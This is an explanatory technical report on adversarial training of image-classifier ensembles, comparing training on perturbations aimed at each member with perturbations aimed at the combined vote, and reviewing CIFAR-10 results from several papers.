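# Adversarial training of ensembles: attacking each classifier or the combined output

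## Ensembles, adversarial examples and the two choices in training

An ensemble is a set of classifiers that together produce one prediction. Suppose three image classifiers, a, b and c, each give a probability for "cat", "dog" and every other class, and the ensemble picks the class with the highest average probability. An attacker can often change the answer for a cat photograph to "dog" by altering the pixels so slightly that a person still sees the same cat. The standard defence is to make such altered photographs during training and teach the classifiers the correct labels for them. A single classifier trains on alterations that fool it, but for an ensemble there are two options. One is to find a single alteration that fools the combined prediction and train a, b and c on the same altered photograph. The other is to find a separate alteration for each classifier, so that each trains on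 a photograph that fools it in particular.

Published experiments disagree on whether it is better to attack each classifier or the combined output, partly because they also differ in other ways. This report uses *member* for an individual classifier in an ensemble, which papers also call a sub-model, base classifier or expert.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified so that a trained model gets it wrong. The modification is called the *perturbation*, written δ, and it has to be small because a large one could change what the input actually shows. Papers on images usually set a size limit ε and allow any perturbation that changes no colour value by more than ε. A common limit is 8 out of 255, which some papers write as 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. With this limit, a colour value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to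 108. The attacker may change every colour value in the image. An image from CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total.

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its architecture and parameters. For an ensemble, that means every member and the voting rule. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) concede that these are very strong assumptions but justify them as a way to test a model against the worst case. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and may have to rely on *transfer*, in which a perturbation made for one classifier also fools another.

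The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works on the loss, a number L that is small when the classifier gives the true label y a high probability and grows as that probability falls. (For the usual cross-entropy loss, L is minus the logarithm of the probability of y.) Training lowers the loss by changing the classifier's parameters θ. PGD holds the parameters fixed and raises the loss by changing the image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this update, where S is the set of allowed perturbations:

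$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each colour value, the slope of the loss as that value rises. PGD keeps only the sign of the slope, so that each value moves up or down by the same step α. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has strayed past the size limit. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8, and started each time from a random point inside the limit. Seven such steps could move a value by 14, so the projection does real work. (The procedure climbs, despite its name: it is descent on the negative of the loss.)

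PGD finds a high loss, but not necessarily the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They therefore conjecture that no other gradient-based attack will do much better. The conjecture offers less reassurance about defences that make the gradients uninformative, which is one reason Vassilev and colleagues ask for *adaptive attacks*, designed for the particular defence being tested.

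Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the worst allowed perturbation for the current parameters. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters to minimize the average of this worst-case loss over the data D. In practice the two alternate. PGD alters a batch of images, an ordinary training step lowers the loss on the altered batch, and PGD starts over against the updated classifier. Danskin's theorem guarantees that such a step reduces the worst-case loss if the functions are smooth and the maxima are exact. Neither condition holds for real networks, where the method is justified by the observation that the loss does go down.

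Adversarial training gives only partial protection and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. A wide residual network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the ordinary way labelled 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, which is its *clean accuracy*. With adversarial training, clean accuracy was 87.3%. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network labelled 45.8% of images correctly, which is its *robust accuracy* against that attack.

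The min-max formula has one set of parameters θ and one loss L. An ensemble of M members has M sets of parameters and M + 1 outputs, counting the combined one. The formula therefore doesn't specify which output to attack or which output to improve in the training step. A single classifier has only one output, so it is easy to miss that these are two separate choices.

### Three voting rules

What the combined output is depends on how the members vote. *Soft voting* averages their class probabilities:

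$$F(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(x)$$

Here $p_m(x)$ is the list of probabilities from member m. *Logit averaging* averages the members' logits, the raw scores a network produces before it computes probabilities, and then converts the result into probabilities. *Majority voting* ignores the scores and counts each member's top class as one vote. *ATHENA* (2020), a framework that pools many weak defences, implements all three.

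The rules can disagree. Suppose there are only two classes, and a, b and c give "cat" probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.01. Majority voting picks "cat", and so does soft voting, with an average of 0.54. Logit averaging picks "dog" because logits are unbounded. A probability of 0.8 puts the logit for "cat" about 1.4 above the logit for "dog", while 0.01 puts it about 4.6 below. If a and b drop to 0.6, soft voting also picks "dog", but majority voting still picks "cat". An attacker may therefore need to push only one member very far to defeat logit averaging, but must flip two of the three to defeat majority voting.

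*Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) reports that majority voting withstood attacks better than summed logits. Part of that advantage could come from the difficulty of attacking a vote count directly. Most tiny changes to the image leave the count unchanged, so its gradient is zero, which gives PGD no direction to follow, and the attacker must use a smooth substitute. In the formulas that follow, F is the soft-voting output.

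### The two perturbations

With this notation the two options from the opening example look as follows:

$$\delta_m = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(p_m(x+\delta),\,y\big) \qquad\qquad \delta_{\mathrm{ens}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(F(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The *member-specific perturbation* $\delta_m$ maximises the loss of member m, so an ensemble of three members needs three perturbations per image. The *ensemble-level perturbation* $\delta_{\mathrm{ens}}$ maximises the loss of the combined output, so each image needs only one. PGD approximates both, and the procedure differs only in which output's gradient it uses. The distinction appears in early work on the subject. *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compared attacks that follow one classifier's gradient with attacks on the ensemble.

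For soft voting with the cross-entropy loss, a line of calculus connects the two gradients:

$$\nabla_x L(F(x),y) = \sum_{m} w_m \nabla_x L(p_m(x),y), \qquad w_m = \frac{p_m(y\mid x)}{\sum_j p_j(y\mid x)}$$

So at each step, an attack on the vote follows a weighted mix of the directions that attacks on the members would take. Each member's weight is the probability it gives the true label, divided by the sum of those probabilities across all members. If a, b and c give the true label probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their weights are 60%, 33% and 7%. Classifier c is already wrong, and it has little influence on the next step.

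Not every attack on several models at once weights them this way. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) fuses the models' logits and attacks the result. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) looks for single inputs that defeat many separate models. Its attack maximises the mean of the models' own losses, so every model still to be defeated contributes an equal share of the gradient. Under equal weights, classifier c would count for a third instead of 7%. Two papers that describe a joint attack may therefore use rather different methods.

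### Attack target and training loss

After creating the altered image, the developer still has to choose which loss the training step lowers. A *member loss* is computed from one member's output and its gradient updates only that member, while a *joint loss* is computed from the combined output and its gradient updates all of them. With soft voting and cross-entropy, the joint loss gives member m the same correction as its own loss would, multiplied by the weight $w_m$ introduced earlier. The joint loss therefore shrinks the correction most for the member that gets the image most badly wrong.

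This choice matters even when there is no attacker. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) found that in ordinary training a joint loss generally gives worse ensembles than independent training of the members, although the joint loss is exactly what counts at test time. The explanation starts from an identity:

$$\text{joint loss} = \text{mean member loss} - \text{diversity}$$

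Diversity measures how far the members' predictions lie from the ensemble's. Training can increase this term by driving the members' outputs apart even though they have learned nothing different, and the resulting ensemble generalises badly. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) disputes that this happens in general. It reports that a structurally similar loss, applied to outputs averaged over several brain recordings, worked well for decoding speech, and it attributes the earlier failure to the particular networks and problems. The effect of the loss is therefore unsettled even without adversarial examples, which is a good reason to keep track of which loss is used in adversarial training.

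Training can attack each member or the combined output, and it can apply the loss to either, which gives four combinations. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023) attacks each member and trains it on its own loss. It uses an *output-code ensemble*, in which each member makes one two-way decision and the decisions together form a codeword for the class. *Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) uses PGD to attack the averaged output and updates all members with a loss on that output, as if the ensemble were one large network. *Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also attacks the ensemble as a whole, but trains each member on its own loss.

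None of these methods exactly matches the remaining combination, but *Synergy-of-Experts* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) comes closest. In its first phase of training, each member is attacked separately, and all members are then updated together on every altered image using one shared loss. That loss approximates the loss of whichever member does best on the image, whereas a soft-voting ensemble would use the loss of the members' averaged output. This suits the method's design, which uses the most confident member's prediction instead of a vote.

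| | Member loss | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Member-specific perturbation | Philippon and Gagné: each member trains on images that fool it, and could do so alone | Cui and colleagues (nearest example): images that fool one member go to all, and one shared loss updates them |
| Ensemble-level perturbation | Li and colleagues: all members train on the same altered image, each on its own loss | Grefenstette and colleagues: all members train on the same altered image as parts of one model |

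Methods on a diagonal of this table differ in both choices. Grefenstette and colleagues compared their ensemble with one whose members were adversarially trained separately and only averaged at test time, so a gap between the two could come from the attack or from the loss. Li and colleagues sort six earlier methods into three that attack the combined output and three that attack members. In their experiments, the first three also train all members with one Adam optimiser for 150 epochs, while the other three give each member its own SGD optimiser and train for 120 epochs.

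They object that with a shared optimiser the members cannot update on their own losses. But if the total loss is a plain sum of member losses and the members share no parameters, each member's gradient still comes only from its own loss, even with a shared optimiser. Philippon and Gagné run a cleaner comparison that keeps the member loss and changes the attack, though the function that the attack maximises also changes, from a hinge loss on one member to cross-entropy on the ensemble.

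### Robust features

Some of the arguments about these choices concern what the members learn, and use terms from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is a *robust feature* if it still agrees on average under the worst allowed perturbation, $\mathbb{E}[\inf_{\delta} y f(x+\delta)] \ge \gamma$ for some γ > 0. A useful feature that does not meet this condition is *non-robust*, and an attacker can use it to mislead the classifier. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds, but the inner maximum in adversarial training raises the loss when a classifier relies on non-robust features.

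Two papers challenge this account. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples don't use non-robust features and instead exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are real features at all.

### Another method with the same name

The phrase "ensemble adversarial training" also refers to a different method. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) train a single model and add adversarial examples made with other, fixed models to its training data. Those other models take no part in the prediction. Grefenstette and colleagues explain the difference. Li and colleagues use the name for training voting ensembles and cite the 2017 paper for it, so readers have to check which method the name refers to in a given paper.

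## The case for attacking the combined output

People who deploy an ensemble use only its combined prediction. An attacker who wants the answer "dog" for a cat photograph gains nothing by fooling member a if b and c outvote it, so the perturbations that matter are the ones that change the combined prediction. Grefenstette and colleagues therefore treat the ensemble as a single network whose last layer is an average. The min-max formula of adversarial training stays the same, with θ standing for the parameters of all the members together and L for the loss of the averaged output F. Training lowers the same worst-case loss that the attacker will later try to raise. Adversarial training of each member on its own instead lowers M separate losses, one per member, in the hope that this will also lower the loss of the combined output.

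The more ambitious argument is that members can compensate for each other's errors. Suppose that a, b and c each fail on a different third of the allowed perturbations of the cat photograph. An attack on any one member succeeds, so none of the three is robust on this image. But for any allowed perturbation, two members still give "cat" a probability of, say, 0.8 while the third gives it 0.1. The average is 0.57, so the ensemble is always right. Training on member-specific perturbations would keep correcting all three members for failures that never make the ensemble wrong. Those corrections can lower clean accuracy, as adversarial training usually does.

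Attacking the combined output has some theoretical support. In *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that a weighted vote can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images if, for every weighting of the perturbed images, some available classifier does slightly better than chance on them. This condition is surprisingly mild, because no classifier has to withstand every perturbation of even a single image. However, the theorem only shows that a suitable vote exists, not that gradient descent on a joint loss will find it.

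If every member of a soft-voting ensemble picks the right class, their average does too, so any perturbation that fools the ensemble must fool at least one member. Bui, Le and colleagues (2020) state this as a lemma for two members in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*. Supporters of the combined attack can argue from this that the ensemble has fewer perturbations to defend against than its members do. Bui and colleagues prefer to train on the larger set of perturbations that fool at least one member, because it is more varied.

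### The algorithm

Grefenstette and colleagues start with M networks that differ only in their random initial parameters. They expect this to produce enough variety, because networks that start from different points usually end up at different solutions. They also tried a gating network, which sets how much each network counts for each image, and found that it performed about as well as a plain average.

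Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images x with labels y, and add a little random noise to each image to get the starting point x̃. The noise is there to stop the networks from memorising the training images and hiding the gradient at exactly those points.
2. Run PGD from x̃ for N steps against the loss of the averaged probabilities.

3. Run every member on both the original image and the finished x̃, and compute the joint loss on the two averaged outputs:

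$$J = L(F(x),\,y) + \rho\, L(F(\tilde{x}),\,y)$$

4. Update the parameters of every member with the gradient of J.

ρ sets the weight of the altered images, and it is 1 in the experiments, so clean and altered images count equally. Both terms of J use the averaged output, so the loss doesn't require any member to be right by itself, even on a clean image.

The formula and the algorithm both use the loss of the mean output, but the text beside the formula describes the objective as the mean of the members' losses, which would train each member on its own loss. Anyone who reimplements the method should follow the formula.

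One practical drawback is memory use, because all the members have to be trained together. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *ResNets Ensemble via the Feynman-Kac Formalism to Improve Natural and Robust Accuracies*, name this as the obstacle to very large ensembles, so they also combine separately trained networks.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Grefenstette and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with Wide ResNets, convolutional networks with shortcut connections and many channels per layer. The training attack took seven steps with a limit of 8/255. They trained each model for 500,000 steps on batches of 128 images and repeated the training with three random seeds.

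The comparison models are well chosen. A pair of networks has twice the parameters of one, so it might be more robust merely because it is bigger. One comparison model is therefore a single network widened to have about as many parameters as the pair. A pair might also benefit from averaging alone, however its members were trained, so another comparison model consists of two networks that were adversarially trained separately and averaged only at test time.

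Their names for the attacks need translating. What they call IFGSM, the iterated fast gradient sign method, is essentially the sign-based attack that Mądry and colleagues call PGD. Their own "PGD" moves the image with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each colour value. They ran both for 500 steps, far longer than the training attack:

| Model | Robust accuracy, PGD with Adam | Robust accuracy, IFGSM |
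|---|---|---|
| Two networks, adversarially trained jointly | 52% | 55% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | 47% | 49% |
| One double-size network, adversarially trained | 47% | 47% |
| One network, adversarially trained | 44% | 46% |
| Two networks, no adversarial training | 2% | 13% |

The jointly trained pair is 5 or 6 points ahead of the separately trained one. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error on each figure is only about half a point, too small to explain the gap. Variation between training runs is harder to judge because the paper gives averages over the seeds without their spread.

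Averaging two separately trained networks gained 3 points over a single network under either attack, about a third of what the jointly trained pair gained. Grefenstette and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that robustness comes from adversarially training the ensemble and not from ensembling adversarially trained models.

The pair was more robust without being less accurate on unaltered images. It labelled 87% of them correctly, against 85% for the double-size network and 84% for the single one. These figures come from the training step at which each model did best on the test set under a five-step attack, which somewhat inflates every model's results. But the gap in robustness doesn't depend on that choice. Averaged over the last ten evaluations of training, robust accuracy under a 20-step attack was 52% for the pair and 43% for the single network.

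Two other results suggest that the benefits of ensembling are limited. The pair without adversarial training kept 38% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but only 2% under 500, so its apparent robustness came mostly from stopping the attack early. Going from two to four jointly trained networks added almost nothing, as both ensembles kept 52% accuracy under the 20-step attack.

### The members on their own

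In an appendix, Grefenstette and colleagues take the four-member ensemble apart and attack each member separately. The results are striking:

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 63.8% | 34.4% |
| Member 2 | 79.1% | 43.9% |
| Member 3 | 69.1% | 38.7% |
| Member 4 | 49.0% | 23.7% |
| Ensemble | 87.6% | 49.7% |

Member 4 misclassifies more than half of the clean images, and even the best member is less accurate on them than a network trained alone, which reaches 84%. Yet the ensemble beats its best member by 8.5 points on clean images and by about 6 under attack. Members trained this way can clearly compensate for one another. They also need to, because the joint loss does little to correct a member when the others make up for its mistakes.

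The attacks behind this table are stronger than the earlier ones. Each member converts its logits into probabilities before the averaging, and when a member is very confident, this conversion can leave the attacker almost no gradient to follow. Grefenstette and colleagues therefore attacked the logits directly. They lowered the margin between the true label's logit and the largest other logit, and doubled the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling. Against the whole ensemble, they tried the margin of a randomly chosen member at each step, the worst of the four margins, and the mean of the four. The mean worked best and produced the 49.7%. As a check, they also averaged the same four networks' logits instead of their probabilities, which removes the conversion. That version was 48.7% accurate under attack, and they think the true figure for the original ensemble is unlikely to be much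 lower.

The paper does not report this attack for the two pairs. It brought the four-member ensemble a couple of points below its 20-step result, so the jointly trained pair's 52% may be slightly too high. We don't know whether the separately trained pair would lose as much, so the true gap could be somewhat smaller or larger than 5 points.

Such weak members can still make a fairly robust ensemble. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that this is because a member tends to be more confident on the images where it is robust, so soft voting gives it more influence when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose that, for an image of a cat, one member gives "cat" 0.95 and "dog" 0.05, while each of the other three gives "cat" 0.3, "dog" 0.4 and the rest to other classes. Three of the four members are wrong, but the average is 0.46 for "cat" and 0.31 for "dog".

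They did not test this explanation. The logit-averaging result doesn't help much to test it, because a confident member has extra influence there too. Majority voting would be a better test because it ignores confidence. If the explanation is right, the same four networks should lose much of their robust accuracy under majority voting.

### Attack or loss?

The two pairs differ in both attack target and training loss, so these numbers don't show how much of the 5 points comes from the ensemble-level perturbations.

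A third pair, trained on ensemble-level perturbations with each member learning from its own loss, would largely settle the question. If that pair also kept about 52%, the gain would come from the perturbations. If it fell to 47%, the gain would depend on the joint loss, either alone or together with the attack. The method of Li and colleagues uses this combination but adds a regularisation term, so its results can't replace those of the missing pair.

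Evidence from other work gives little reason to credit the ensemble-level perturbations. When Philippon and Gagné kept the member losses and changed only the attack, attacking the ensemble gave 34.2% robust accuracy, against 41.6% for attacking each member, although they used an output-code ensemble and not a soft vote. The joint loss is also a doubtful explanation, since joint losses have been found to harm ordinary ensembles more often than not. The two choices may only work together, with the joint loss dividing the work among the members and the shared attack revealing where the division fails. That is a guess, and testing it would require all four combinations of loss and attack.

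### Other experiments with the same contrast

At least two other groups have published figures that allow a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, and neither found the advantage. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-20s, much smaller networks with about 0.27 million parameters each, as a baseline for a method that injects noise into the network. Bui and colleagues trained small convolutional networks. One of their baselines attacks and trains the whole ensemble as one model, and a stripped-down version of their own method trains each member on its own perturbations with its own loss. They report the two in separate tables and don't discuss the contrast, but the attack settings match. All the figures below are robust accuracies at a limit of 8/255:

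| Experiment | Members | One network | Trained jointly | Trained separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grefenstette and colleagues, 500 steps | 2 | 44% | 52% | 47% |
| Wang and colleagues, 20 steps | 2 | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.9% |
| Bui and colleagues, 100 steps | 2 | 38.0% | 39.7% | 43.4% |
| Bui and colleagues, 100 steps | 3 | 38.0% | 40.8% | 44.5% |

The difference in Wang and colleagues is too small to favor either side. Bui and colleagues found the reverse order, with a gap of almost 4 points. The order was also reversed when they ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 1,000 images. The jointly trained ensembles had 25.0% accuracy with two members and 25.5% with three, about the same as the single network's 25.1%, while the separately trained ones had 29.2% and 31.5%. These comparisons show that the joint recipe as a whole isn't reliably better, but they have the same confound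 as the original, so they don't show that ensemble-level perturbations are the cause.

The original gain was also unusually large. In Grefenstette and colleagues' experiment, joint training improved on a single network by 8 points. The gain was between 1 and 3 points in the other experiments, and less than 1 point for the five jointly trained ResNet-18s that Zhang and colleagues used as a baseline.

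Network size could explain this, since wide networks may have spare capacity to divide up the work that small ones lack. But the ResNet-18s are not especially small, and the single network in the original experiment may have been a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary adversarial training at the same perturbation limit on a single, somewhat deeper Wide ResNet, which kept 53.8% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD. That is higher than the jointly trained pair's accuracy under its 500-step attack. The attacks and training schedules differ, so the comparison is rough, but a single network with better training may be able to achieve some of what joint training added in 2018.

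Bui and colleagues also provide a way to measure how often one member compensates for the other's mistakes. In their jointly trained pair, both members were right on 24.0% of the images under a 20-step attack, while the ensemble was right on 40.7%. So for about 17% of the images, one member was wrong but the ensemble was still right. In the separately trained pair that share was 7%, but both members were right on 36.1% of the images, and the ensemble reached 43.3%. Joint training did make the members compensate for each other more often, but in this experiment that gain was smaller than the loss from their lower individual robustness.

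## The case for attacking each member separately

Someone who trains each member against its own perturbations also lowers a ceiling on the worst-case loss of the vote. For soft voting with the cross-entropy loss, two inequalities show this:

$$\max_{\delta} L\big(F(x+\delta),y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\delta}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} L\big(p_m(x+\delta),y\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\max_{\delta} L\big(p_m(x+\delta),y\big)$$

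The left side is the loss that Grefenstette and colleagues try to minimise, and the right side is the average of the members' own worst-case losses. The first inequality holds because the loss is a negative logarithm, and the negative logarithm of an average never exceeds the average of the negative logarithms. The second holds because no shared perturbation can raise a member's loss more than that member's own worst perturbation does.

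The upper bound may be much higher than the worst loss of the vote. In the example where a, b and c each fail on a different third of the perturbations, the average of the members' worst losses is 2.3, but the loss of the vote never rises above 0.57.

So the inequalities show that attacking each member separately during training tends to make the ensemble more robust, but not that it works better than attacking the vote. Philippon and Gagné argue that it does work better, at least for output-code ensembles, where an attack on the combined output can succeed while most members' outputs are still correct.

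### Output-code ensembles

Each member of an output-code ensemble answers one yes-or-no question about the image, and the answers together identify the class. Philippon and Gagné trace the idea to Thomas Dietterich and Ghulum Bakiri, who proposed it in the early 1990s. Here is a small code for four classes and six members:

| | Animal? | Cat or ship? | Cat or truck? | Cat? | Dog? | Ship? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
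| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ship | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is the codeword of a class, and each column defines the task of one member. The ensemble compares its members' six answers with the four codewords and predicts the class whose codeword is nearest in Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings of bits differ.

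Suppose the photograph shows a cat and only the "Cat?" member gets it wrong. The answers are then 111000, which is one bit from cat and two from truck, so the ensemble still predicts "cat". If the "Animal?" member also fails, the answers become 011000, which is two bits from cat and one from truck, so the ensemble predicts "truck" even though four of its six members are right.

In general, if any two codewords differ in at least d positions, the ensemble can correct up to (d − 1)/2 wrong bits, rounded down. The closest codewords in the table are three bits apart, so that ensemble can correct one wrong bit. Sometimes an ensemble can correct more than the formula guarantees. *Contrastive ECOC* (Chou and Chen, 2025) gives an example with four classes and ten bits, where the closest codewords are five bits apart. The formula guarantees two corrections, but the example string has three wrong bits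 and is still closest to the correct class's codeword.

The columns matter too, because two members with the same column have the same task and tend to make the same mistakes. The same is true of two members with opposite columns, since "cat?" and "not cat?" are the same question. Philippon and Gagné generate codewords at random until both the rows and the columns are far enough apart.

Their main code has 16 bits for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with a minimum distance of 8, so it corrects three errors. Suppose the codewords for cat and dog differ in exactly eight positions, and an attacker flips four of those eight bits on an image of a cat. The ensemble's output is then four bits from each codeword. If the ensemble breaks the tie in favour of dog, the attack succeeds even though 12 of the 16 members are still right. If the attacker flips a fifth of those eight bits, the output is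 closer to dog than to cat, and the attack no longer depends on how ties are broken.

This count assumes that the ensemble uses Hamming distance, which has no useful gradient. Philippon and Gagné use a smooth substitute. They write the bits as +1 and −1, squash each member's output $z_j$ into the range from −1 to 1, and give class m this score, where $a_{m,j}$ is bit j of its codeword:

$$h_m = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{m,j}\tanh(z_j)$$

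The ensemble predicts the class with the highest score. Only the eight positions where cat and dog differ affect which of the two scores higher. A correct member whose output is at least 1 in the right direction contributes at least 0.76, so five such members contribute at least 3.8 and outweigh three wrong ones, which contribute at most 3 in total. But members that are barely right contribute much less, so with this decoder fewer than four errors can change the prediction.

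### One shared perturbation for all the bits

Before Philippon and Gagné, the usual way to combine output codes with adversarial training was to attack the whole ensemble. Song, Kang and Tay (2021), in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, did this with 30 two-way classifiers on CIFAR-10. They trained all 30 together, with most layers shared. The training loss is the sum of the classifiers' individual losses plus a term that discourages overconfident answers. It is therefore not a joint loss on the decoded class, although the gradient of every classifier's loss reaches the shared layers.

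During training, PGD took 50 steps with a limit of 0.04, and each batch was half unaltered and half altered images. For the test, Song and colleagues ran PGD for 200 steps with a limit of 0.03:

| Model | Robust accuracy without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-20 | 10.9% | 51.9% |
| Output-code ensemble, 30 members | 59.6% | 69.4% |

The shared perturbations helped, adding almost 10 points to the ensemble's robust accuracy, but Song and colleagues did not try separate perturbations, which might have added more. The high starting point of 59.6% is also a reason for caution. Philippon and Gagné note that an earlier output-code ensemble had a reported accuracy of 57.4% under attack, until other researchers reduced it to less than 5% by directly attacking the output bits.

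### The argument for separate perturbations

Philippon and Gagné object to the shared perturbations, and their objection has four steps:

1. To change the prediction of an ensemble with a minimum distance of 8, an attacker may need to fool only four members.
2. A perturbation computed against the combined output therefore need not fool the rest.
3. The members that it doesn't fool still have to train on it. For them it is more or less an arbitrary small change to the image, or in the paper's word "unspecific".
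4. A member that sees mostly unspecific perturbations may therefore keep the non-robust features that adversarial training is supposed to discourage.

At test time the attacker can target whichever members are weakest, and so can exploit the features that training left unchanged. Philippon and Gagné don't state this last point, but the argument depends on it.

The second step of the paper's argument is that an ensemble-level perturbation "cannot" fool all the members. That doesn't follow from the code, which only determines how many errors are enough to fool the ensemble. In the paper's own counts, attacks on ensembles with shared layers often fool about twice as many members as necessary.

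However, the members' different tasks support the second step more strongly than the threshold alone does. In the six-member code above, the right answers to "Animal?" and "Ship?" are the same for cats and dogs. A perturbation that turns "cat" into "dog" can therefore succeed completely without affecting those two members, and the decoder gives PGD almost no gradient for changing them. If two codewords in the 16-bit code differ in eight positions, the same is true of half the members. The argument is weaker for ordinary ensembles. In a soft-voting ensemble, every member has to tell cats from dogs, and an attack that lowers the average probability of "cat" puts at least some pressure on each member that still gets the photograph right.

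The fourth step is also open to the objection that PGD starts again on every batch, against the latest version of the ensemble. Once four weak members have improved, the easiest way to change the prediction may be to fool four others, so over many epochs every member might get its share of relevant perturbations. Whether this happens quickly and evenly enough is an empirical question.

### The procedure

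Philippon and Gagné train 16 separate networks that share no layers. The loss of member n is the hinge loss, in which $a_n$ is the correct bit for the image, written as +1 or −1:

$$\ell_n = \max(1 - z_n a_n,\; 0)$$

The product $z_n a_n$ is positive when the member is right, and the hinge loss falls to zero once the product reaches 1. In every epoch, they run PGD against each member in turn to raise only that member's loss. The member then trains on its own altered copy of the batch instead of the original images. A batch of 100 photographs becomes 16 altered batches, one for each member, and an ordinary training step follows. They expected these perturbations to need fewer PGD steps than perturbations that target the whole ensemble, since each attack only has to change one member's answer.

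When a member is right by a margin of more than 1, its hinge loss and gradient are both zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. If the attack uses the formula unchanged, it adds little more than PGD's initial random noise to such images. Anyone reimplementing the attack can avoid this by dropping the cut-off at zero and increasing $-z_n a_n$ directly. If Philippon and Gagné kept the cut-off, it put their method at a disadvantage, because the cross-entropy loss in the ensemble-level attack has no such flat region.

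### The CIFAR-10 comparison

To test the argument, they trained the same 16-bit ensemble with both kinds of perturbation. The perturbation limit was 0.031, and each PGD step was a third of that. The test attack took 200 steps against the whole ensemble on 2,000 test images and returned the last successful perturbation instead of the final one. A second version of the attack replaced the cross-entropy loss with the margin between the class scores.

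| Perturbations in training | PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, cross-entropy attack | Robust accuracy, margin attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.8% | 26.4% | 26.6% |
| Member-specific | 2 | 80.7% | 41.6% | 41.7% |
| Member-specific | 5 | 75.2% | 44.2% | 44.6% |
| Ensemble-level | 2 | 80.5% | 34.2% | 35.4% |
| Ensemble-level | 5 | 78.2% | 36.4% | 38.1% |
| Ensemble-level | 10 | 77.5% | 34.8% | 36.1% |

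The two-step rows make the best comparison because their clean accuracy is nearly the same. Compared with the ensemble that had no adversarial training, both methods lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points, but ensemble-level perturbations raised robust accuracy by 7.8 points and member-specific ones raised it by 15.2. The 7.4-point difference is well beyond the sampling error for 2,000 images, though the paper doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs.

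With five steps, the gap in robust accuracy is about the same, at 7.8 points, but the member-specific version is now 3 points worse on clean images. Going from two steps to five lowered its clean accuracy by 5.5 points and raised its robust accuracy by only 2.6. Philippon and Gagné consider the two-step version the best compromise, and for most purposes it probably is.

The ten-step row shows that a lack of attack steps does not explain the ensemble-level version's lower robust accuracy. Attacking 16 networks at once could be a harder optimisation problem than attacking one, and so might need more than two steps. But with five times as many steps, the ensemble-level version reached only 34.8%, which is within the noise of its two-step result. There is no ten-step run for the member-specific version, so we don't know whether its robust accuracy would have kept rising.

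The results match the argument's prediction, but they are not direct evidence for its last step, because accuracy alone doesn't show which features the members learned. The switch from hinge loss to cross-entropy may also have contributed. A shared perturbation that raises the sum of the 16 hinge losses would remove this difference, and it would also attack every member whose hinge loss is above zero. If it worked as well as the separate perturbations, the problem would be the decoder's loss rather than the sharing of a perturbation.

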